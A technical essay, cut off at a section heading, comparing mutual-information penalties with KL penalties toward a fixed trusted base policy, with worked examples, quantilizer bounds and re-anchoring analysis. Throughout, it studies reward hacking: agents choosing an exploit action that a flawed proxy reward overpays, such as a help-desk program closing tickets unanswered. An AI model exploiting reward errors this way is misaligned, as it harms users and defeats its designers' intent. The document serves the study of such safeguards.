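# Mutual-information costs with optimized priors versus KL penalties toward a fixed trusted base policy

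## Two penalties that look alike

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, a number that scores what it does. An agent that pursues reward without limit can run into two different problems. It may need more memory or computation than it has, or the reward may be a poor measure of what its designers want. Researchers in economics, psychology and machine learning have addressed both problems with what looks like the same method. They subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a reference distribution over actions, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

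Some models measure the penalty against the agent's own average behaviour, which shifts as the agent learns, while others measure it against a fixed distribution that the designers chose beforehand because they trust it. The two penalties share most of their algebra, so it is easy to attribute the advantages of one to the other.

### States, actions and references

Suppose a program handles help-desk tickets, three quarters of them routine and one quarter unusual. The state, $s$, is the kind of ticket, and the action, $a$, is either to write a reply or to close the ticket without one. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. This program closes 10% of routine tickets and 70% of unusual ones without a reply.

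The marginal action distribution is how often the policy takes each action, averaged over the states it encounters. Here the program closes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 25% of all tickets unanswered and replies to the other 75%.

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken under the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\rho(a|s)}.$$

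With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If experienced staff close only 1% of tickets unanswered, whatever the kind, the program's behaviour on unusual tickets has a divergence from theirs of 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.99) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.01), or about 2.62 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Tishby and Polani point out in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* that it becomes infinite if the policy gives some probability to an action that the reference rules out.

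Mutual information measures how much the actions depend on the state. It equals the KL divergence of the policy from its own marginal action distribution, averaged over states. It is 0.17 nats for the help-desk program. It is zero for a program that closes every ticket unanswered, because that program's action reveals nothing about the ticket.

If we measure the same two policies against the staff's habits instead, the original program has an average divergence of 0.76 nats, and the program that closes everything has one of ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

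The staff's habits here serve as a base policy, a reference that the designers fix before optimization and trust, to some stated degree, to avoid bad outcomes. An optimized prior is instead a reference that the agent chooses together with its policy to minimize the penalty. For any given policy, the prior that minimizes the penalty is that policy's marginal action distribution.

A proxy reward is the measured reward that the agent optimizes, which may differ from what the designers want. If the help desk rewards its program for tickets closed per hour, that rate is a proxy reward. A hidden cost is harm that the proxy reward leaves out, such as customers never getting an answer.

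### Two objectives and one solution

With a fixed base policy $\pi_0$, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

With an optimized prior $\rho$, it solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,\rho}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot)\big)\Big].$$

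At the optimum, $\rho$ is the marginal action distribution and the penalty becomes the mutual information between states and actions, divided by β. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, derive the mutual-information objective from the fixed-prior objective by asking which prior would serve the agent best on average. *MIFLOW* (2026), a paper on online reinforcement learning, writes both penalties as log ratios that differ in a single term.

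A base policy may depend on the state, as when a language model gives different replies to different prompts, but an optimized prior must be the same in every state. If the agent could tune the prior separately for each state, it would set the prior equal to the policy and the penalty would vanish.

The constant β is the inverse temperature, the strength of reward relative to the penalty. In the form above, a larger β means a weaker penalty. Much of the literature on language models instead subtracts β times the divergence, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this convention, as do *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) and many papers between them. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a reader who copies a recommended value from one literature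 to the other without inverting it can turn a strong penalty into a weak one.

For a given reference, both objectives have the same solution:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\rho(a|s)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a'}\rho(a'|s)\,e^{\beta r(s,a')}.$$

The policy is proportional to the reference times exp(β × reward), and $Z(s)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Fix a state and move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective then becomes

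$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log Z(s)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best response to that reference.

Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for a reply and 2 for closing a ticket unanswered, in both states. The formula then raises the share of tickets closed unanswered from the staff's 1% to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5. The base policy limits the shift toward the higher-reward action, but less so as β increases.

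If the agent also optimizes the prior, it closes every ticket, whatever the value of β. Its prior puts all the probability on closing, the mutual information is zero, and the agent gets the full reward of 2 with no penalty.

With a fixed base policy, the shared formula gives the policy directly. With an optimized prior, it is one of two equations that must hold together, because the prior and the policy depend on each other. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, splits the problem into an inner problem with the marginal held fixed and an outer problem of finding the best marginal. The outer problem is the hard part because the best marginal usually has no closed form and need not be unique.

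The contrast is clearest in the limit of small β, where the penalty grows without bound. An agent with a fixed reference stops optimizing and returns to that reference, whatever it is. An agent with an optimized prior keeps optimizing but ignores the state. Genewein and colleagues observe that it settles on one response for all states, the one with the highest expected reward.

### Where the mutual-information cost comes from

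The optimized prior comes from rate-distortion theory, a branch of Claude Shannon's information theory concerned with how well a sender can convey a message through a channel that cannot carry all of it. The aim is to find the least information that keeps the expected error below a chosen level. This problem becomes the second objective above if the message is treated as the state, the received signal as the action and the error as negative reward. In 1972 Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published an algorithm for such problems that alternates between finding the best policy for a given prior and the best prior for that policy.

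Economists took up the idea as rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity, and used this to explain sluggish behaviour that others had attributed to adjustment costs. Matějka and McKay (2015) showed that with finitely many options, the best choice probabilities follow the exponential formula, weighted by the optimal marginal.

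Tishby and Polani extended the accounting from single decisions to long sequences. They wanted to know how much reward an organism can collect with limited informational bandwidth, since processing uses up resources. In psychology, the same model is called policy compression, and the mutual-information cost is called policy complexity. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) illustrates the model with three states and three actions. Two states share a rewarded action, and the third has its own. An agent with little capacity is biased toward the shared action even in the third state, where that action earns nothing. A standard agent with the same β, which has no marginal term in its policy, spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong actions. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman,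 2025) notes that the two agents behave alike when the optimal marginal is uniform.

In all this work, the reward is assumed to be right and the agent to be limited. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, a shop's recommender sees what a customer has bought and suggests something else. The ideal suggestion for that purchase is worth 3 but is worth nothing after any other purchase, while the bestseller in the right category is worth 2.2. If the recommender lacks the capacity to tell a laptop buyer from a monitor buyer, and the two are equally common, then a laptop sleeve earns 1.5 on average and the category bestseller earns 2.2. The bestseller is the better choice because it scores well across many states, and nobody had to trust it beforehand.

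### Where the fixed reference comes from

The other line of work is more loosely connected, with no direct descent from one part to the next. One early part is KL control, which Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen and others developed in the 2000s for reasons unrelated to safety. It treats control as a perturbation of a system that already has dynamics, and it finds the best policy by minimizing a KL divergence. According to Tishby and Polani, the attraction was that researchers could then compute the policy with methods of probabilistic inference.

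Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, introduced in 2016, are meant for cases where the reward can't be fully trusted. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't account for crashes. A maximizer might cause a crash while pursuing a profit. A quantilizer instead samples from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by proxy reward. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it, so that strange and extreme plans stay rare even when they score well. A quantilizer has no KL penalty, but its caution also comes from a fixed distribution that someone has reason to trust.

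Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought the fixed reference into wide use. People compare a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. Ziegler and colleagues, who credit the KL constraint to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, gave several reasons for penalizing departure from the original model. The penalty keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward is still valid. In their experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

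Later texts emphasize the second of these reasons, which concerns flaws in the reward and applies however capable the agent is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy which maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as a language prior and a trust region, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) includes trust in its definition, which specifies a "known (reliable) reference policy".

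However, a penalty with a fixed prior can also be motivated by the cost of processing. Ortega and Braun (2012) start from that cost in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, though their prior is given in advance, as in RLHF. They assume that a change of behaviour costs more the less probable it was, and that a change in two steps costs the sum of the steps. They show that only a logarithm of the probability satisfies both assumptions. Genewein and colleagues interpret such a cost concretely. An agent that draws candidate actions from its prior until one passes a test needs, on average, at least as many draws as the exponential of the KL divergence. Closing every ticket, at 4.61 nats from the staff's habits, takes about a hundred draws per ticket. The penalty measures this effort and does not depend on whether the staff's habits are good.

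Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, find both kinds of reference in the literature on information costs. Some measures start from a fixed plan that makes all actions equally likely. Others fit the prior to the agent's behaviour, so that an agent whose goal always lies to the north or east is not repeatedly penalized for ruling out south and west. On the RLHF side, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that the penalty's motivation is not widely understood, and offers another interpretation, in which the original model is a Bayesian prior and the reward is evidence. A penalty's stated purpose therefore does not establish what it protects against, and the protection has to come from the reference itself.

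### What counts as a safety property

In this comparison of the two penalties, "safe" means that some harm is bounded, under stated assumptions, even though the designers cannot see that harm in the reward. This is narrower than other senses of the word, such as predictable, moderate or similar to what people do.

Let $c(s,a)\ge 0$ be a cost that nobody has written down. A safety property limits the expected value of $c$ under the trained policy, using only what the designers know or are willing to assume. Taylor's result for quantilizers is a limit of this kind, since it shows that sampling from the top tenth of the base distribution incurs at most ten times the base distribution's expected cost. At the help desk, where the staff close 1% of tickets unanswered, a program that samples this way would close at most 10% unanswered, even if its reward favoured closing them all and no one had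 thought to count the customers left waiting.

If a penalty reduces reward hacking (exploiting errors in a proxy reward) in an experiment, that is evidence that it helps, but this standard also requires a bound. Making behaviour simpler is not enough either, because the simplest help-desk policy is to answer nobody. A bound is also only as good as its assumptions. If the staff already close one ticket in ten without a reply, the same factor of ten allows the program to close every ticket that way.

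## The exact difference between the two penalties

When the reference is the same in every state, the average KL divergence from it is a sum of two terms, and optimizing the prior removes one of them. Let $p(s)$ be how often state $s$ occurs and $\bar\pi(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a|s)$ the marginal action distribution. For any policy and any such reference $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\rho\big)\Big]=I(S;A)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi\,\|\,\rho\big).$$

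The proof takes one line. Multiply and divide by the marginal inside the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\rho(a)}=\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\bar\pi(a)}+\log\frac{\bar\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

The first term on the right, averaged over states and actions, is the mutual information by definition. The second term depends only on the action, so its average is the divergence of the marginal from the reference. This divergence measures drift, or how far the policy's average behaviour has moved from the reference.

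Drift is never negative, and it is zero only when the reference equals the marginal. An agent that can choose its prior therefore chooses the marginal, which removes drift from the penalty. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, use this argument to prove that the marginal is optimal. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, take the same step for language models, with prompts as states and answers as actions.

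The help-desk program has an average divergence of 0.76 nats from the staff's habits. Of this, 0.17 is mutual information and 0.60 is drift (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). For the program that closes every ticket, all 4.61 nats are drift.

For a given policy and β, the two penalties differ by exactly the drift divided by β. The penalty toward a fixed, state-independent base is always at least as large as the mutual-information penalty, so an agent that keeps it low also keeps its mutual information low. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy can have zero mutual information and still be arbitrarily far from the base policy the designers trust.

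### An exploit that needs no information

A simple example has two equally likely states and three actions. Action $a_1$ is right in the first state and $a_2$ is right in the second. The right action earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns 0. The third action, $x$, exploits an error in the proxy reward and earns 2 in both states. The base policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ a probability of 0.495 each and $x$ a probability of 0.01. Four simple policies compare as follows, with divergences in nats.

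| Policy | Proxy reward | Mutual information | Drift from base | Total divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base | 0.515 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Right action in each state | 1 | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.703 |
| Always $x$ | 2 | 0 | 4.605 | 4.605 |

The mutual-information cost is highest for the one policy that does the task properly, because only that policy's action depends on the state. Always choosing $x$ has zero mutual-information cost and earns the highest possible reward, so with an optimized prior it is the best policy at every β.

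With the fixed base, the exponential formula gives

$$\pi^*(x|s)=\frac{0.01\,e^{2\beta}}{0.01\,e^{2\beta}+0.495\,e^{\beta}+0.495}.$$

The probability of $x$ is 0.039 at β = 1, 0.28 at β = 3 and 0.75 at β = 5, and it passes one half at about β = 3.9. The base policy makes the exploit less likely but does not rule it out. Each unit increase in β multiplies the probability of $x$ relative to that of the right action by $e$.

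With an optimized prior, the exploit $x$ can displace the right action even if it earns less than the 1 that the right action earns in each state. Without $x$, the best an agent with an optimized prior can do at β = 1 is to choose the right action 73% of the time, which is worth 0.62 after subtracting the information cost. If $x$ earns more than 0.62 in both states, the agent therefore always chooses it. With a reward of 0.7, for example, the agent would choose $x$ with probability 1 under the optimized prior and about 0.011 under the fixed base.

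The same arithmetic favoured the category bestseller in the shop example. That is sensible if the reward is correct, but the mutual-information cost is the same whether the action is a bestseller or an exploit.

### How the algorithm leaves the base behind

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between the best policy for the current prior and the best prior for that policy:

$$\pi^{(m+1)}(a|s)=\frac{\rho^{(m)}(a)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\rho^{(m)}(a')\,e^{\beta r(s,a')}},\qquad \rho^{(m+1)}(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,\pi^{(m+1)}(a|s).$$

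Suppose the prior starts at the base in the example above, with β = 1. The first policy update then gives the fixed-base solution, in which $x$ has probability 0.039. The prior is then replaced with the new marginal, so the second policy update starts from 0.039. Every round multiplies the odds of $x$ by the same factor, $2e^{2\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$, which is 3.97 at β = 1. Over five rounds, the probability of $x$ rises from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.14, 0.39, 0.72 and 0.91.

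The factor is greater than one for every positive β, so a stronger penalty only delays the result. At β = 0.1, $x$ takes 31 rounds to pass one half.

The algorithm converges in the one-step problem for two reasons. First, each update maximizes the objective over either the policy or the prior, so the objective never falls. Second, as Tishby and Polani note, the KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments. This makes the objective jointly concave in the policy and prior, so it has no local maximum below the global one where the algorithm could get stuck. According to the tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), Imre Csiszár rigorously proved convergence some time after the algorithm was discovered.

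However, the updates can settle on a suboptimal policy if the starting policy gives some action zero probability. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund, 2017) states that a policy is globally optimal exactly when it satisfies both update equations with its own marginal as the prior, but this needs a qualification for actions that the prior excludes. In the example, "always $a_1$" satisfies both equations because an action with zero prior probability never gets any, yet this policy earns only 0.5. Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid the problem by requiring the first policy to give every action some probability in every state.

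Under that condition, Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the shortfall from the best attainable objective, averaged over the first $M$ rounds, is at most

$$\frac{1}{M\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a\log\frac{1}{\pi^{(0)}(a|s)}\Big].$$

In the example, the constant is ln 100, or 4.605, because the least likely action starts with a probability of 1%. The bound is nearly tight over the first six rounds at β = 1, where the average shortfall is 0.763 and the bound is 0.768.

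That constant is also the drift of the policy "always $x$" from the base. With a fixed base, the agent incurs this penalty on every decision for as long as it keeps choosing $x$. With an optimized prior, the shortfalls over all rounds add up to ln 100 divided by β, and after that choosing $x$ carries no penalty. Starting the prior at the trusted base therefore affects how long the algorithm takes but not where it ends, unless the base gives $x$ zero probability.

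*A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (2023) proves that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is a special case of mirror descent, a method that improves an objective in steps and uses a divergence from the previous point to keep each step short. *Efficient Computation of the Quantum Rate-Distortion Function* (2023) likewise derives the rate-distortion updates as mirror descent with a step size of one. Because the divergence is always measured from the previous point, mirror descent does not keep penalizing distance from the starting point.

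### Why sequences of decisions are harder

So far we have treated the state frequencies as fixed. In a sequential problem, the agent's actions affect which states come next, so changing the policy also changes the state distribution over which the marginal is averaged.

Value iteration is the usual way to solve sequential problems. It estimates each state's future reward from its immediate reward and the estimates for the states that may follow, and repeats this until the estimates settle. With a fixed reference, the algorithm can update each state separately. Leibfried and Grau-Moya point out that an optimized prior prevents this, because the best prior depends on what the policy does in all the other states. The standard proofs of convergence and of a unique optimal value therefore do not apply directly.

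They fix this by computing the marginal with a state distribution that does not depend on the policy. For any given set of value estimates, the Blahut–Arimoto updates then converge to the solution at the rate given above. But the theorem covers only one application of the Bellman operator, and the evidence that the values converge under repeated applications comes from small grid worlds. Tishby and Polani made a similar simplification, treating all states as equally likely when they computed the action prior, and left a convergence proof to later work.

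The simplification also changes the penalty when the assumed state frequencies differ from the real ones. The prior is then not the agent's true marginal, so by the identity the penalty still includes some drift. This drift does not protect against a harmful average, though, because the prior still changes with the policy. If the agent chooses $x$ in every state, the prior puts all its probability on $x$, whatever the assumed frequencies.

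Tanaka and colleagues keep the true state distribution. Unlike in KL control, the designer need not specify a reference in advance, which they write is convenient but makes the problem nonconvex. They illustrate this with an example that has two states and two time steps. Each action names the state the agent moves to next, and changing state incurs a cost of 1. Both states are equally likely at the start.

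The objective, which adds the mutual information to this cost, has two local minima and a saddle point. At one minimum, the agent always names the first state. It makes a mistake half the time at the first step and never at the second, when it already knows where it is. It uses no information, and its total cost is 0.5. At the other minimum, the agent always names the second state, with the same total cost. The saddle point is the best policy that treats the two states alike. Its total cost is 0.76, which is higher because such a policy keeps the state uncertain, so the agent has to distinguish the states again at the second step.

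The general algorithm of Tanaka and colleagues sweeps forward through time to update the marginals and backward to update the policy. It can converge to any of these points, depending on where it starts, and they guarantee only that the limit is stationary. In the example, the agent also reduces its information cost by steering the world into a state where it no longer needs observations, which cannot happen in a one-step problem.

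Learning algorithms often estimate the marginal as they go. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) start with a uniform prior and update it after every action as a moving average of the agent's choices. At each step, they subtract a multiple of $\log\pi(a|s)-\log\rho(a)$ from the reward. The moving average lags behind changes in behaviour, so the penalty still includes some drift, which fades as the average catches up. With a smoothing rate of 0.01, the initial prior has less than 1% of the weight after 500 actions.

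### References that see the state

The identity extends to references that depend on the state, as in RLHF. Let $z$ be the part of the state that the reference can see and $\bar\pi(a|z)$ the policy's average over all states that share the same $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot|z)\big)\Big]=I(S;A\,|\,Z)+\mathbb{E}_z\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot|z)\big)\Big].$$

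The first term is now the information that the actions carry about the part of the state hidden from the reference. This reduces to the earlier identity if the reference sees none of the state. If the reference sees the whole state, the first term is zero and the penalty is all drift, measured separately in each state. The usual RLHF penalty is of this second kind, so it does not penalize answers for depending on the prompt in the same way as the original model's answers.

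If the agent can also optimize a reference with full information, the penalty vanishes and the agent maximizes the proxy reward. In the two-state example, it would choose $x$. If $x$ did not exist, it would choose the right action every time, without the 0.693-nat penalty this policy received before.

A learned reference therefore constrains the policy only through limits on the reference's inputs or on which policies it can represent. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) limit the inputs in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*. They train a default policy alongside the agent and hide part of the state from the default policy. For a simulated body that walks to a target, the default policy might receive the position of the limbs but not the target. With several tasks, it might receive the state but not which task the agent is on. The default policy learns by imitating the agent,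 and the best default policy is the agent's average behaviour over all histories that give the default policy the same inputs.

Hiding information from the default policy stops it from becoming a copy of the agent. It also encourages the agent to reuse behaviour, such as a way of walking, across goals. But Galashov and colleagues state that their objective favours no particular behaviour in advance, since the default policy is learned too. If the same exploit works for every goal, a default policy that cannot see the goal will learn the exploit as readily as it learns to walk.

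Limiting which references the agent may choose has a different effect. Suppose that in the two-state example the agent may choose any state-independent reference that gives $x$ a probability of at most 2%. It will choose one that gives $x$ exactly 2%, and at β = 1 the policy then takes $x$ with probability 0.075, compared with 0.039 under the original base. The reference is partly learned, and $x$ remains rare only because of the 2% ceiling, which someone had to set because they had reason to distrust $x$.

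These cases are easy to confuse in work on language models. Tutunov and colleagues use the mutual-information objective to derive a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) with a learnable prior. DPO trains a model on pairs of ranked answers without a separate reward model. They recover many existing DPO methods by choosing different priors. Setting the prior to the frozen original model gives standard DPO, and setting it to the model from the previous round gives a variant called DICE.

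Tutunov and colleagues' derivation assumes a prior over answers that is the same for every prompt, but the priors that recover these methods depend on the prompt. The exponential formula still holds for any such prior that stays fixed during optimization, but the penalty can no longer be interpreted as mutual information. The derivation therefore shows that the methods share a mathematical form, but not that their penalties limit the same quantity.

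### Re-anchoring

Some training methods keep the reference policy fixed for a round, then replace it with the current policy. Within each round, the penalty is an ordinary KL penalty toward a fixed reference. Over many rounds, the penalty toward the original base policy weakens by an amount that is easy to calculate if each round is optimized exactly.

Let $\pi_0$ be the original base and let each round find the exact optimum relative to the previous policy. Then

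$$\pi_k(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(a|s)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)}\;\propto\;\pi_{k-2}(a|s)\,e^{2\beta r(s,a)}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{k\beta r(s,a)}.$$

The normalizing constants depend only on the state, so they cancel when the final policy is normalized. Thus $k$ exact rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round from the original base at $k\beta$. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* for training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here, so their effective value is $\beta/k$. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the same equivalence and extends a performance guarantee to rounds that only approximate the optimum.

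The probability of $x$ in the two-state example at β = 1 develops as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base kept fixed | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Re-anchored to the current policy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Blahut–Arimoto (prior set to the marginal) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

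All three procedures give the same result after the first round. The exploit then spreads a little more slowly with re-anchoring than with the Blahut–Arimoto updates, because the re-anchored reference keeps information about which action is right in each state. The Blahut–Arimoto updates lose that information by averaging over states.

In each of the six re-anchored rounds, the new policy is at most 0.14 nats from the previous one, and the six divergences add up to 0.67 nats. Yet the final policy is 3.83 nats from the original base. KL divergences do not add up along a path, so a team that monitors only the distance from the latest reference could miss most of the movement away from the original base.

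Shu and colleagues see the same growth as an advantage. If a model rarely solves a hard problem, a fixed set of its own attempts may contain no correct solution to train on. Re-anchoring makes correct solutions more common before the model generates its next batch of attempts, but a solution with zero probability under the original model stays at zero in every round. Re-anchoring also amplifies exploits that earn a high reward and have nonzero probability under the original model, so its value depends on whether the reward is right.

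One way to slow the process is to flatten the current policy before using it as the next reference. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) does this in a control problem by raising the policy's density to a power α below one and normalizing it. Without this flattening, the random variation that the controller needs for learning dies out. The paper notes that each round of its method improves a different objective because the reference keeps changing.

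For the discrete policies considered here, flattening makes the effective value of β approach β/(1 − α) instead of growing without limit. But it also weakens the influence of the original base, whose exponent shrinks to $\alpha^k$ after $k$ rounds. With β = 1 and α = 0.5 in the two-state example, the effective value approaches 2 and the probability of $x$ approaches 0.87. One round from the original base at the same effective value gives $x$ a probability of only 0.12, because the flattened references eventually no longer reflect the low probability that the base assigned to $x$.

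Actual training rarely reaches the exact optimum in any round, so the result can depend on how the policy is optimized as well as on where the optimum lies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence and compares repeated resets of the reference with a weaker penalty toward the original reference. The learned reward behaved as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper seeks an explanation in the dynamics of optimization, which the exact calculation leaves out.

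## What a fixed base policy guarantees against hidden costs

A fixed base policy can protect against costs that nobody has written down, but how well it does so depends on how training limits departures from it. The simplest limit to analyse is a likelihood-ratio cap, which stops any action from becoming more than a set number of times as likely as under the base policy. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers satisfy such a cap by construction. A KL penalty guarantees one only if the proxy reward is bounded.

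### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer ranks the actions available in a state by proxy reward and takes them from the top until their total probability under the base policy is $q$. It then samples from this set in proportion to the base probabilities. Each action in the set becomes $1/q$ times as likely as under the base policy, and every other action gets zero probability. If the last action would take the total past $q$, the quantilizer counts only enough of that action's probability to reach $q$.

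No action can therefore have a probability above $\pi_0(a|s)/q$. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's policy and $c$ is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a|s)\,c(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,c(s,a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The proof does not depend on which actions are costly, how large the cost can get or how the cost relates to the proxy reward.

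Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal for a given worst-case bound on hidden cost. If a policy makes one action 50 times as likely as the base does, and the hidden cost falls on that action alone, the policy's expected cost is 50 times the base's. So the worst-case factor for any policy is its largest likelihood ratio. Among policies whose ratios never exceed $1/q$, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward, because it raises the best action's probability as far as the cap allows before moving on to the next best. A contributor to the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since other methods also keep a policy close to a safe one.

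In the two-state example, the exploit $x$ and the right action together have probability 0.505 under the base policy. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.505 keeps these two and discards the wrong action. It chooses the right action 98% of the time and $x$ 2% of the time.

Another contributor to the same discussion suggests a simple approximation, drawing $N$ actions from the trusted model and taking the best. This rule also caps each action's probability, because an action can be chosen only if it appears among the $N$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its base probability.

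The guarantee applies to each sample the quantilizer draws, whether that is one decision or a whole plan. If it samples ten decisions separately with $q$ = 0.1, a sequence of ten can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy. Sampling the whole ten-step plan at once limits the increase to a factor of 10. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, along with cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

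### When imitation or plain optimization does better

The theorem assumes that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base policy is small. To see what happens without these assumptions, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines a robust reward problem with a set of actions, an explicit reward $U$, a class of possible implicit rewards $I$ and a distribution $D$ of human demonstrations, which serves as the base policy. True performance is $U+I$, but the agent knows only $U$ and $D$. The demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if the average implicit reward under $D$ is at least $-k$. The idea is that a good teacher will demonstrate whatever the instructions leave out.

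Carey compares strategies by the performance they guarantee for every implicit reward that the $k$-adequate demonstrations allow. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can get.

| Implicit reward of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-k/q$ |
| Never above $c$ | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-k/q-c(1-q)/q$ |
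| Never below $-c$, no upper limit | Optimization or imitation | The larger of $\max U-c$ and $\mathbb{E}_D[U]-k$ |
| No limit either way | Imitation | $\mathbb{E}_D[U]-k$ |

The extra term in the second row covers hidden benefits that the quantilizer may discard. Suppose 1% of the base policy's actions do hidden harm of 100 and another 1% do hidden good of 100. The base's average hidden effect is zero, so it looks safe. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, for an expected loss of 10. If benefits and harms are unlimited, so is this loss, and only exact imitation keeps the benefits and harms in the proportions that made the base acceptable.

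When hidden costs are limited, an optimizer can lose at most $c$ to them. It should therefore take the action with the highest explicit reward, unless imitating the base policy guarantees more.

Even if every hidden effect is a cost, the best $q$ depends on how much cost the base already incurs. In the two-state example, the guarantee $\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-k/q$ gives three answers:

- If $k$ is below 0.01, the best choice is $q$ = 0.01, which means always choosing $x$. The hidden cost of $x$ is then at most 1, so $x$ really is at least as good as the right action.
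- If $k$ is between 0.01 and 0.515, the best choice is $q$ = 0.505. With $k$ = 0.1, this guarantees a performance of 0.82, compared with 0.415 for copying the base.
- If $k$ is above 0.515, the best choice is $q$ = 1, which is imitation. The base's hidden cost then exceeds its proxy reward, and any selection would multiply the loss.

Carey also warns about methods that choose a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. When there are very many actions, each has a base probability close to zero, so a policy that always takes the same one has an enormous likelihood ratio and no useful guarantee. A KL penalty avoids this failure because its optimal policy is spread over many actions, but it does not cap the ratio in general.

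### What a KL limit bounds

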